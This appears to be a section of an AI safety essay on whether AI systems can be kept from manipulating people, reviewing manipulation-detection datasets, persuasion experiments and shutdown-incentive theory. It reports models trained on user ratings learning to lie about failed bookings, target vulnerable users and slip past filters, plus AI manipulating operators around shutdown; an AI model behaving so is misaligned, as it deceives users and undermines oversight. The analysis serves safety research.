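In *MentalManip* (2024), three annotators judged whether each dialogue in a set of film dialogues contained manipulation. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.596. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five college students made the same judgment about scenes from reality television, and their kappa was 0.429. If raters called half the items in each set manipulative, chance agreement would be 0.5, and two raters would disagree on about 20% of the film dialogues and 29% of the television scenes.

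The usual remedy is a majority vote. If the students' disagreements were independent mistakes about a right answer, each student would be wrong about 17% of the time and a majority of five only about 4%. But the students found accusation, denial and feigned innocence particularly hard to label. If they differ over what should count, more training data won't help, and a majority vote gives only the most common view, so a different group of raters might have put the boundary elsewhere.

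Agreement tends to be lower when the question is more detailed. In *CLAIM* (2025), four researchers labelled courtroom dialogues themselves. On the 100 dialogues they compared, their agreement about which techniques a manipulator had used was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale. In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), people ranked alternative answers by how manipulative they were, and alpha was no higher than 0.23, even after the researchers left out four ambiguous categories. A class rule may need these finer judgements, because an assistant often chooses between several wordings of the same advice.

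Some developers get more consistent labels by selecting their raters. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) kept only annotators who matched at least 85% of the existing labels on 100 *MentalManip* dialogues. This excludes careless raters, but also careful ones who disagree with the existing labels. High agreement among those who remain is therefore weak evidence that they draw the boundary of manipulation in the right place.

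Experts don't clearly do better. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked academics who study manipulation and influence to label a small number of difficult chatbot replies. The experts' agreement with lay raters was slightly worse than chance (alpha = −0.046), and their agreement with a language model was higher (alpha = 0.15).

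### How accurate are language models as detectors?

Akbulut and colleagues used that language model to look for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. On clear examples labelled by experts, its accuracy was 94.8%, and it found 93.8% of the tactics present. They also built a harder test, without obvious negatives, from replies that an earlier version of the model had flagged and two people had each labelled. The model's accuracy on this test fell to 57.3%.

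*CogManip* (2026) compared a model's manipulation scores with human scores for 1,680 dialogues. Some annotators used the full scale from 0 to 120 and others used much less of it, so the researchers rescaled each person's scores before comparing them. The correlation was 0.459, which means that the two sets of scores share only about a fifth of their variation, though *CogManip* presents it as strong evidence that the model is reliable. Part of the gap may come from inconsistent scoring by the annotators, which no detector could closely match.

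Under a class rule, if the detector misses manipulation, it puts the manipulative trajectory in the same class as the honest ones, and the AI prefers that trajectory whenever it brings more reward. If the detector flags an honest argument as manipulative, the AI loses its reason to prefer that argument to silence.

When manipulation is rare, even a good detector can produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose a detector catches 94% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and one reply in a hundred is manipulative. Among 10,000 replies, it flags 94 of the 100 manipulative ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about five in six flagged replies are honest. A company can have people check flagged replies before it punishes anyone, but a class rule has no such check unless its designer adds one. Urgent warnings may be the honest replies most likely to be flagged,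 because they resemble appeals to fear.

### Do manipulative tactics change minds?

A detector could agree perfectly with its raters and still mark the wrong influence. Akbulut and colleagues tested this by separately measuring how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third of participants read cards that argued for one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards a particular view. One version of its instructions also told it to use manipulative tactics, while the other gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

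Only the policy conversations were searched for tactics. In those, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one tactic when its instructions called for tactics, compared with 8.8% when the instructions gave only the goal. Both versions changed views and willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, and their effects were similar, with no detectable difference between them.

Results for the other subjects were mixed. For investments, both versions made people more likely than the cards did to reverse their view and to stake part of their bonus on it. The manipulative version was better only at strengthening views people already held. For supplements, the manipulative version reversed more people's views than the goal-only version or the cards did, and the goal-only version was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing view. People in India also responded differently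 from those in the UK and the US on most measures, so a rule learned in one country may not suit another.

People were less likely to move towards the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups. These are only correlations. Fear may have put people off, or the model may have used it on people who were already resisting.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar mismatch in everyday advice. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o about matters such as loneliness, investing and privacy, and rate a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, which was either harmful, such as making the user more dependent on it, or meant to benefit the user. The researchers scored the conversations with prompts from four existing methods for detecting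 manipulation or judging persuasion, but the scores didn't correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved.

Shen and colleagues also asked language models to predict the change in belief directly. The predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, though some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. A designer could build a class rule on such predictions, but it would mark both the warfarin warning and a lie, because both change what the user believes. A rule that marks only tactics would not mark the warning if it contained none, but it would also let the AI prefer most of what Gemini did in the policy experiments when it was given only a goal.

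### Does persuasive power come from information?

If AI systems don't persuade through fear and guilt, they may do so through facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the views of 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Models told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 percentage points, while those told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader mostly listens and draws out the other person's experiences. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion.

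Training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The researchers and professional fact-checkers assessed 466,769 claims with help from GPT-4o.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with several groups of people. Participants rated a UK policy, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. The table gives effects in percentage points, relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

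| Human persuaders | Their effect | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead seems to depend on how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut everything else it wrote, so this doesn't isolate the effect of information. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of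 the variation in persuasive effect. It isn't clear whether each claim adds something or a long list simply makes a case look strong.

The number of accurate claims explained less of the variation, 75%, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive effect. Participants also failed to notice inaccuracy, as the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

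Accuracy therefore needn't fall as persuasiveness rises. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. But rewarding an AI for changing minds encourages it to add claims and gives it little reason to check them, since listeners barely penalise false ones, so developers would have to reward accuracy separately.

This is a problem for a class rule that exempts facts and arguments because they appeal to reason. The exemption would leave the AI free to prefer one of the most effective kinds of influence yet measured. Even if the exemption covered only true claims, the AI could still present many that favour the side it gains from, just as the assistant could mention the damp in one flat and not the noise in the other.

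The persuasion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A class rule that compared only people's final views would miss most of this influence. But people may act on a view before it fades. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to a professional canvasser. Months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

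### Training a model to please its users

In these experiments, people told the models what to argue for. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when nobody asks a model to manipulate users but training rewards it for getting a thumbs-up. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In repeated rounds, the researchers trained the model towards highly rated conversations and away from poorly rated ones.

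Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model learned to encourage users who wanted support for drug use or violence. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions users were considering. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users the booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and tended to give the model lower ratings when it admitted one. Several Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this kind of training.

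In the therapy conversations, the researchers made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful encouragement, and gave those users background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to give these users harmful encouragement and the other 98% appropriate advice. Suppose such encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by 1 and lowers anyone else's by 1. Encouraging everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, but encouraging only the vulnerable users raises it by 0.02. Training therefore rewards the model for telling the two groups apart, however few vulnerable users there are.

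Targeting also makes labels harder to collect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 500 conversations would include only about ten with them. Training with that share of vulnerable users did not change the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training data made the model look safer on those tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data.

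The researchers then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This is close to using a learned boundary between acceptable and unacceptable influence. They tried several versions of the filter, which often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter recognised most of the harmful replies, but the model being trained could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that got through. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather.

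The schedule rule would have the opposite strengths. Talking a user out of a booking changes his instruction, so the rule leaves the AI with no motive to do it. The lie doesn't change his instruction, so the AI can still prefer to tell it. A designer could combine the rule with a filter for false statements, but neither would help the therapy users, whose instructions may stay the same and who may hear nothing false.

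There seems to be no direct replication of these results, with real or simulated users. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators on lower-stakes questions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, study the related case of models that compete for audiences, and cite a growing body of research on the promise of training with simulated users. However, *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic than the real people they talked with, but less sycophantic than simulated users. Simulated users may therefore be easier to please than real ones, which would exaggerate how quickly a model learns to flatter. This objection applies less to the targeting result, which requires only that a small minority of real users reward bad advice.

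### What a learned boundary leaves out

Raters can label only what they notice. Someone who reads the conversation about the two flats sees accurate statements about damp but can't tell that the assistant left out the noise, and someone who reads only the messages about a booking can't tell that the tool failed. Designers can expose both cases by giving raters the tool's records and a list of relevant facts. Helping raters is harder when a conversation contains 37 checkable claims, and participants in the 2026 persuasion study could hardly tell when such claims were false. A model trained on similar people's impressions would learn to classify fluent falsehoods as honest argument.

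Training against the detector makes its gaps matter more. To make models more persuasive, one method in the 2025 persuasion study generated at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would persuade best. Suppose an assistant drafts twelve manipulative replies, and each has a 6% chance of escaping the detector, about the share of tactics that Google DeepMind's judge missed in clear cases. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one draft escapes is 1 − 0.94¹² ≈ 52%. With fifty drafts, it is 95%. Real drafts would share many features, so the chances wouldn't be independent, but training would also teach the model which features escape detection.

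A preferential gap doesn't remove this pressure if the class rule relies on the detector, because the AI can still prefer any manipulative reply the detector misses. The designer can retrain the detector on labelled examples of each newly discovered trick, but the AI then gains from whatever the new detector misses. To check whether this is happening, the designer needs a second detector, or a group of raters, whose judgements never enter the AI's training.

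## Can the unranked region be defined without first defining manipulation?

A designer who checks one manipulation detector with another still needs somebody to recognise manipulation. The same was true of baselines, philosophical definitions and people's own judgements. This suggests a general objection to preferential gaps, which looked attractive partly because, unlike penalties and prohibitions, they seemed not to require a definition of manipulation. If the class rule needs that definition too, gaps haven't saved the designer the work of providing it.

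Suppose a class rule works exactly as the designer wants, putting two trajectories in different classes if they differ in the manipulation they contain and in the same class if they differ only in legitimate influence or side effects. When any trajectory is compared with one in which the AI manipulates nobody, the rule separates the two exactly when the first contains manipulation. The rule is therefore a complete test for manipulation, and the designer could have used it to write a prohibition.

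The charge of circularity is that a designer needs the test before specifying a gap. A designer who had the test might still prefer a gap to a penalty, because a gap doesn't depend on an estimate of how much the AI could gain.

Carey and Everitt ran into a similar circle with shutdown. They proved that an AI leaves its user no worse off, on average, than a neutral level if it meets three conditions:

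- It obeys every request to shut down.
- It is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would never leave the user below the neutral level on average. This stops it from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable.
- It keeps the user vigilant, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the AI continue has lower expected utility than stopping it.

A designer needs the user's true utility function to check caution and vigilance directly. But a designer who had that function could build an AI that maximised it, and would have much less use for shutdown requests. Carey and Everitt suggest substitutes that don't require the function, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, or favouring actions whose effects are small or reversible. They expect some of these to fall short, because their proof requires the user to be vigilant with probability one.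 A designer of class rules can likewise look for a substitute for manipulation that is easier to observe.

### Two examples that no formal rule can separate

Carroll and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that a purely formal substitute exists. Their examples of Bob and the conspiracy theories and of Diana and the nudges use the same model with different labels.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is one correct way to behave in such a case, the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify it. Suppose an AI starts at random in either Bob's situation or Diana's, and that it should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. Any objective that depends only on the structure leads to the same behaviour in both situations, so it must be wrong in at least one.

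A class rule based on that structure likewise either removes the AI's motive to nudge Diana or leaves it a motive to convert Bob.

Carroll and colleagues assume opposite verdicts on Bob and Diana for the sake of argument, but their own ratings are less clear-cut. They rate leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess, since she may have good reason not to want to be bothered. By those ratings, a rule that left both people alone would do quite well. The verdicts are firmer for other pairs. A single model could also describe both the pupil who comes to enjoy mathematics and the novelist who comes to accept weaker chapters, since each gives something a low score before the change and a high one after it. But few people would want an AI to treat good lessons and flattery alike.

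The scores may not distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, even though becoming a conspiracy theorist is surely worse for Bob than a nudge is for Diana. Carroll and colleagues argue that developers have to learn the scores from people's feedback and could easily learn similar numbers in both cases, especially without a common scale for comparing different people or different selves. Bob cannot protect himself by exaggerating either. Over a hundred steps, his natural self would have to score the first conspiracy below −8,900 to outweigh the later approval of his influenced self, who could then exaggerate in return.

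An obvious objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts: conspiracy theories are mostly false, exercise is healthy, and Diana may have installed the trainer herself. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but answer that designers will find it very hard to include everything relevant and to get people to express it in scores. To be sure of success, designers would need the correct reward functions, which Carroll and colleagues don't expect anyone to have. A general system also faces too many such choices for designers to settle each one by hand. A social media feed, for example, may affect people's hobbies, travel plans and party loyalties whatever it shows.

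Another of their results shows that a richer description isn't enough. They prove that once designers have chosen how to score whole trajectories, an ordinary decision process can represent that choice, as long as each state records the full history and the reward arrives at the end. A rich enough description can therefore express any verdict on Bob and Diana, but somebody still has to supply the verdict. Likewise, a class rule that used full histories could sort trajectories in any way, but the designer would still have to decide which facts in the history mattered.

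Suppose the designer adds a record of whether the person asked for the influence. This distinguishes Diana, if she installed the trainer, from Bob without a theory of manipulation. But a lonely user might ask for constant praise, so the designer also adds whether the praise is accurate. Even accurate praise can be a way to keep someone talking. There may always be another pair of cases that match on every listed fact but deserve different treatment, until the list includes whatever makes an influence manipulative. The counterexamples to philosophers' definitions of manipulation also suggest this, though it isn't a proof. For a narrow product such as an exercise app, a short list may be good enough.

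### A region that only has to contain manipulation

The unranked region doesn't have to match manipulation exactly, though both the charge of circularity and the argument from Bob and Diana assume that it does. A designer can leave unranked a larger region that includes manipulation along with much else, just as a hospital can keep all visitors out of a ward without knowing which of them are infectious. To do so, the designer needs to find some fact that manipulation must change to succeed, though other things may change it too.

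Thornley's equal-length condition defines the unranked region for shutdown without defining manipulation. An AI might delay shutdown by lying to its owner, frightening him, blocking the button or working so well that he keeps it on. People may disagree about which of these count as manipulation, but any method that delays shutdown makes the trajectory longer, and length is easy to observe. If the designer leaves all differences in length unranked, the AI has no motive to delay shutdown by any of these methods. The drawback is that it also has no motive to earn a later shutdown honestly.

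That loss is small because people rarely need an AI to influence when they switch it off. They usually know that they have finished with it or dislike what it is doing. There are exceptions, such as an AI that is halfway through moving a company's files and should mention that stopping would lose some of them, but the owner can ask for such notices in advance.

Defining shutdown also takes some work. Carey and Everitt point out that abruptly switching off a system running an electricity network could be dangerous, and that switching off a system that has passed its work to other agents may achieve nothing. But they note that whether an AI obeys a shutdown request, unlike whether it is cautious or keeps people vigilant, doesn't depend on what people value.

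Leaving influences unranked puts more value at risk for beliefs and instructions than for shutdown, because changing beliefs and instructions is much of what an assistant is for. Suppose a user makes 1,000 requests in a month. In 2 of them he would benefit from the assistant's advice about when to switch it off, in 50 from hearing that his instruction is mistaken, and in 900 from learning something. If each of these influences is worth 1, leaving them all unranked puts a value of 2 at risk for shutdown, 50 for instructions and 900 for beliefs. Any realistic numbers would show a similar pattern.

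The designer can recover some of this value by rewarding particular influences under the instruction already in force, as with the warning about ibuprofen. This also partly answers the charge of circularity, because the designer can list clear cases of legitimate influence, such as warnings about drug interactions, missed deadlines and product recalls, without saying what would make an unlisted influence manipulative.

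The same method can separate Bob from Diana. Suppose Diana tells the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, and following this instruction is worth 3 to the AI, minus a penalty of 1. If she could either stay on the couch or get up, with or without a nudge, nudging her is better by 2 for each outcome. The AI therefore nudges her without gaining anything from her change of mind. Bob has given no such instruction, so the AI gains nothing by showing him conspiracies.

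A list of this kind can't anticipate everything people would want to hear, such as the argument that led the trainee lawyer to teaching. An AI can also use a listed influence misleadingly, as the assistant did when it warned its user about the damp in one flat but not the noise in the other.

A region based on instructions also leaves ranked any manipulation that benefits the AI without changing the instruction, as with the flattered novelist. Carey and Everitt give a similar example for shutdown. Half the time, an operator wants the AI to shut down, and they reliably say whether they do unless the AI manipulates them. Manipulation also gives the AI extra reward if the operator lets it continue. Carey and Everitt consider two "indifference" methods that both remove the AI's incentive to influence the operator's request. Under both, the AI still manipulates the operator for the extra reward,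 and the operator's expected utility is −1/4, worse than if the AI had shut down.

An AI that follows classwise dominance would apparently also manipulate, because manipulation raises its score in one class without lowering it in the other.

### Four ways to avoid a definition

A designer who wants a smaller region than "everything in a person's mind" has four main options that don't begin with a definition.

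| Method | What the designer needn't define | What it still assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named channels, such as shutdown, instructions and feedback | Which ways of changing a message are manipulative | The channels are the ones that matter, and someone can tell when two messages mean the same | The AI manipulates people without changing what passes through the channels |
| Unanimity among a person's possible selves | Which self is right | Someone knows which selves are possible, and the baseline is acceptable | A self that only manipulation could produce vetoes useful help |
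| Learned labels | Manipulation, in words | Raters share a concept and can see the relevant facts | The AI gains from whatever the trained model misses |
| Asking the person | Any general standard | The AI hasn't already altered the answer, and interprets it correctly | The AI changes or misreads the answer |

The schedule rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose uses one named channel, instructions, but it still takes some judgement to decide which instructions count as the same. "Check the citations" and "please check the citations" should, but "check the citations quickly" perhaps shouldn't. If every wording counts as a separate instruction, the AI can't compare two trajectories when the user says "please" in only one of them. If the designer groups wordings by meaning, someone has to decide when meanings match, but that is much easier than deciding whether an AI manipulated someone.

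Feedback is harder to treat as a channel. A user who rates twenty answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down can produce more than a million different patterns of ratings. Developers also train models on such ratings, and Williams and colleagues found that this can teach a model to deceive its users. If an AI should have no preference about its ratings, developers need another signal to teach it what good work is.

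A list of channels also fails to cover influence through any channel it doesn't name. Carey and Everitt imagine an AI that cures cancer but also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant user needn't shut it down, because its overall effect is good. The designer could add decisions about computing power, passwords, payments and permissions to the list. This seems to be the best use for named channels, because these decisions can give an AI power, logs record them, and people seldom need an AI's encouragement to make them.

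Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't expect gaps in preferences to settle everything, and argue more broadly that an assistant should follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Those standards would have to cover how an assistant may persuade people, so somebody would still have to write rules about manipulation, though not necessarily the person who designed the class rule.

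Unanimity requires someone to know which selves a person could become. Carroll and colleagues sketch how developers might learn this by studying many people. The developers would learn how people in different cognitive states score the AI's actions, then use records to estimate how people move between states. The method assumes that different people can share a state and change in the same ways, and that the records cover every kind of change. To cover the changes that manipulation causes, the records would have to include manipulated people. To leave those people out, the developers would have to identify manipulation first.

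Carroll and colleagues also consider adding selves that a person could never reach, such as an ideally informed one. This makes the veto stricter, because each added self must also prefer the AI's policy to inaction. By their own ratings, unanimity already works well or nearly well in four of their five examples, and its result in the fifth is hard to assess.

Learned labels come closest to answering the circularity objection as stated, because people can recognise many things they can't define. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about AI assistance for a similar reason. People generally manage to help one another acceptably without an agreed theory of how to help someone whose preferences change, and AI systems might learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs.

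But ordinary helpers weren't trained in a way that rewards whatever their friends fail to notice. Raters also need instructions. If the designer only asks them whether a message is manipulative, each rater applies their own concept, and they disagree about many dialogues. Any guidance the designer adds to make their answers more consistent is a partial definition of manipulation.

### When an AI misreads what people tell it

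Asking the person works only if the AI understands how its own behaviour affects the answer. Carey and Everitt illustrate this with two shutdown games and a method called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A CIRL agent tries to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know at the start what the person wants, so it learns from what they say and do.

In both games, an operator prefers option 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the AI has to choose an option on their behalf. Before the operator reports a preference, the AI decides whether to manipulate them. If it doesn't, the report is accurate. If it does, the report moves one step up in the first game and one step down in the second, with 0 and 2 counting as neighbours. (Carey and Everitt's text says that the second operator always reports accurately, but their caption and the AI's best policy fit only a downward shift.)

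An AI that knows which game it is in can manipulate the operator and then correct for the shift. The table shows the operator's expected utility.

| What the AI does | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the operator alone and obeys | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Manipulates, then corrects for an upward shift | More than 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Manipulates, then corrects for a downward shift | −2/3 | More than 2/3 |

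Suppose the operator wants option 1 in the second game. After the manipulation, they report 0. An AI that believes it is in the first game assumes the manipulation moved the report up from 2, so it chooses 2. It makes this kind of mistake whatever the operator wants, and it would have done better to shut down, which has a utility of 0.

Carey and Everitt say that a CIRL agent manipulates the operator whenever it considers one game more likely than the other. But on the utilities they report, the agent would need more confidence than this unless manipulation had a very high utility. If manipulating the operator yields 0.8 when the AI is right about the game, it has a higher expected utility than obeying only if the AI is more than about 91% sure. An AI that recognised it couldn't tell the games apart would obey, so the danger is an AI that is wrongly confident about how people respond to it.

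A preferential gap between reports wouldn't remove the AI's reason for manipulating the operator. The AI manipulates because it expects a better overall result once it has corrected the report. It isn't trying to make one report more common, since all three are equally likely with or without manipulation.

The policy of leaving the operator alone and obeying does equally well in both games, and the AI can follow it without knowing how manipulation would distort the report. This is a good argument for not tampering with people's answers, even when the AI expects to be able to interpret them afterwards. But in these games, one action is defined as manipulation from the start. An assistant that asks a real user what he wants has to choose a way to ask, and a designer who tells it to leave his answer alone still has to specify which ways of asking leave it alone.

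### Which mistake is worse?

If a designer draws the region without fully defining manipulation, it will be wrong in places. It may leave some manipulation ranked or some legitimate influence unranked. Carroll and colleagues see a similar trade-off for AI objectives in general. Designers can be conservative and risk favouring inaction, or make difficult judgements about acceptable influence and risk getting them wrong.

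If manipulation stays ranked, the harm grows with the AI's ability, because a more capable AI finds more opportunities to manipulate people and uses them better. The loss from leaving legitimate influence unranked depends mostly on how much people needed that influence. It can still be severe, since a user who isn't warned about ibuprofen may bleed.

People who suffer from either mistake may not notice it. Manipulation can change the judgement someone would need to recognise it, and people can't tell that a warning is missing if they didn't know it existed. But testers can check for missing warnings because they know the right answers in advance. For example, they can send an assistant a thousand orders that include dangerous combinations of drugs and count how often it warns about them. A similar test for manipulation would reliably cover only the kinds that people already agree are manipulation.

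A company could also compare its users with people who haven't used its assistant, but it may not want to if manipulation brings in money. Carroll and colleagues warn that developers will face strong economic incentives that often conflict with users' well-being. Customers are also likely to complain sooner about an assistant that withholds useful advice than about one that flatters them. So a company that responds to complaints will tend to shrink the unranked region, even where it is already too small.

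A designer who is unsure about some kind of influence can compare the expected costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that an influence of that kind is manipulative. Let M be the cost of leaving it ranked if it is manipulative, and L the cost of leaving it unranked if it is legitimate. Leaving it unranked has the lower expected cost if pM > (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (L + M).

Suppose the influence is persuading people to give the AI more computing power. If M is 99 and L is 1, the designer should leave it unranked whenever p is above 1%. For warnings about dangerous drugs, M might be 2 and L might be 98, and the designer should keep them ranked unless p is above 98%. In both cases, a rough estimate of p is enough, so the designer doesn't need a definition of manipulation that settles every case.

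However, p has to describe the AI's influence once the AI has a motive to exert it. Perhaps one in a hundred comments that colleagues make about each other's priorities is manipulative. If an assistant receives more reward whenever its user gives up on the citations, a far larger share of its comments could be manipulative. A designer who estimates p from ordinary human conversation will therefore tend to leave too many influences ranked, especially where the AI has the most to gain.
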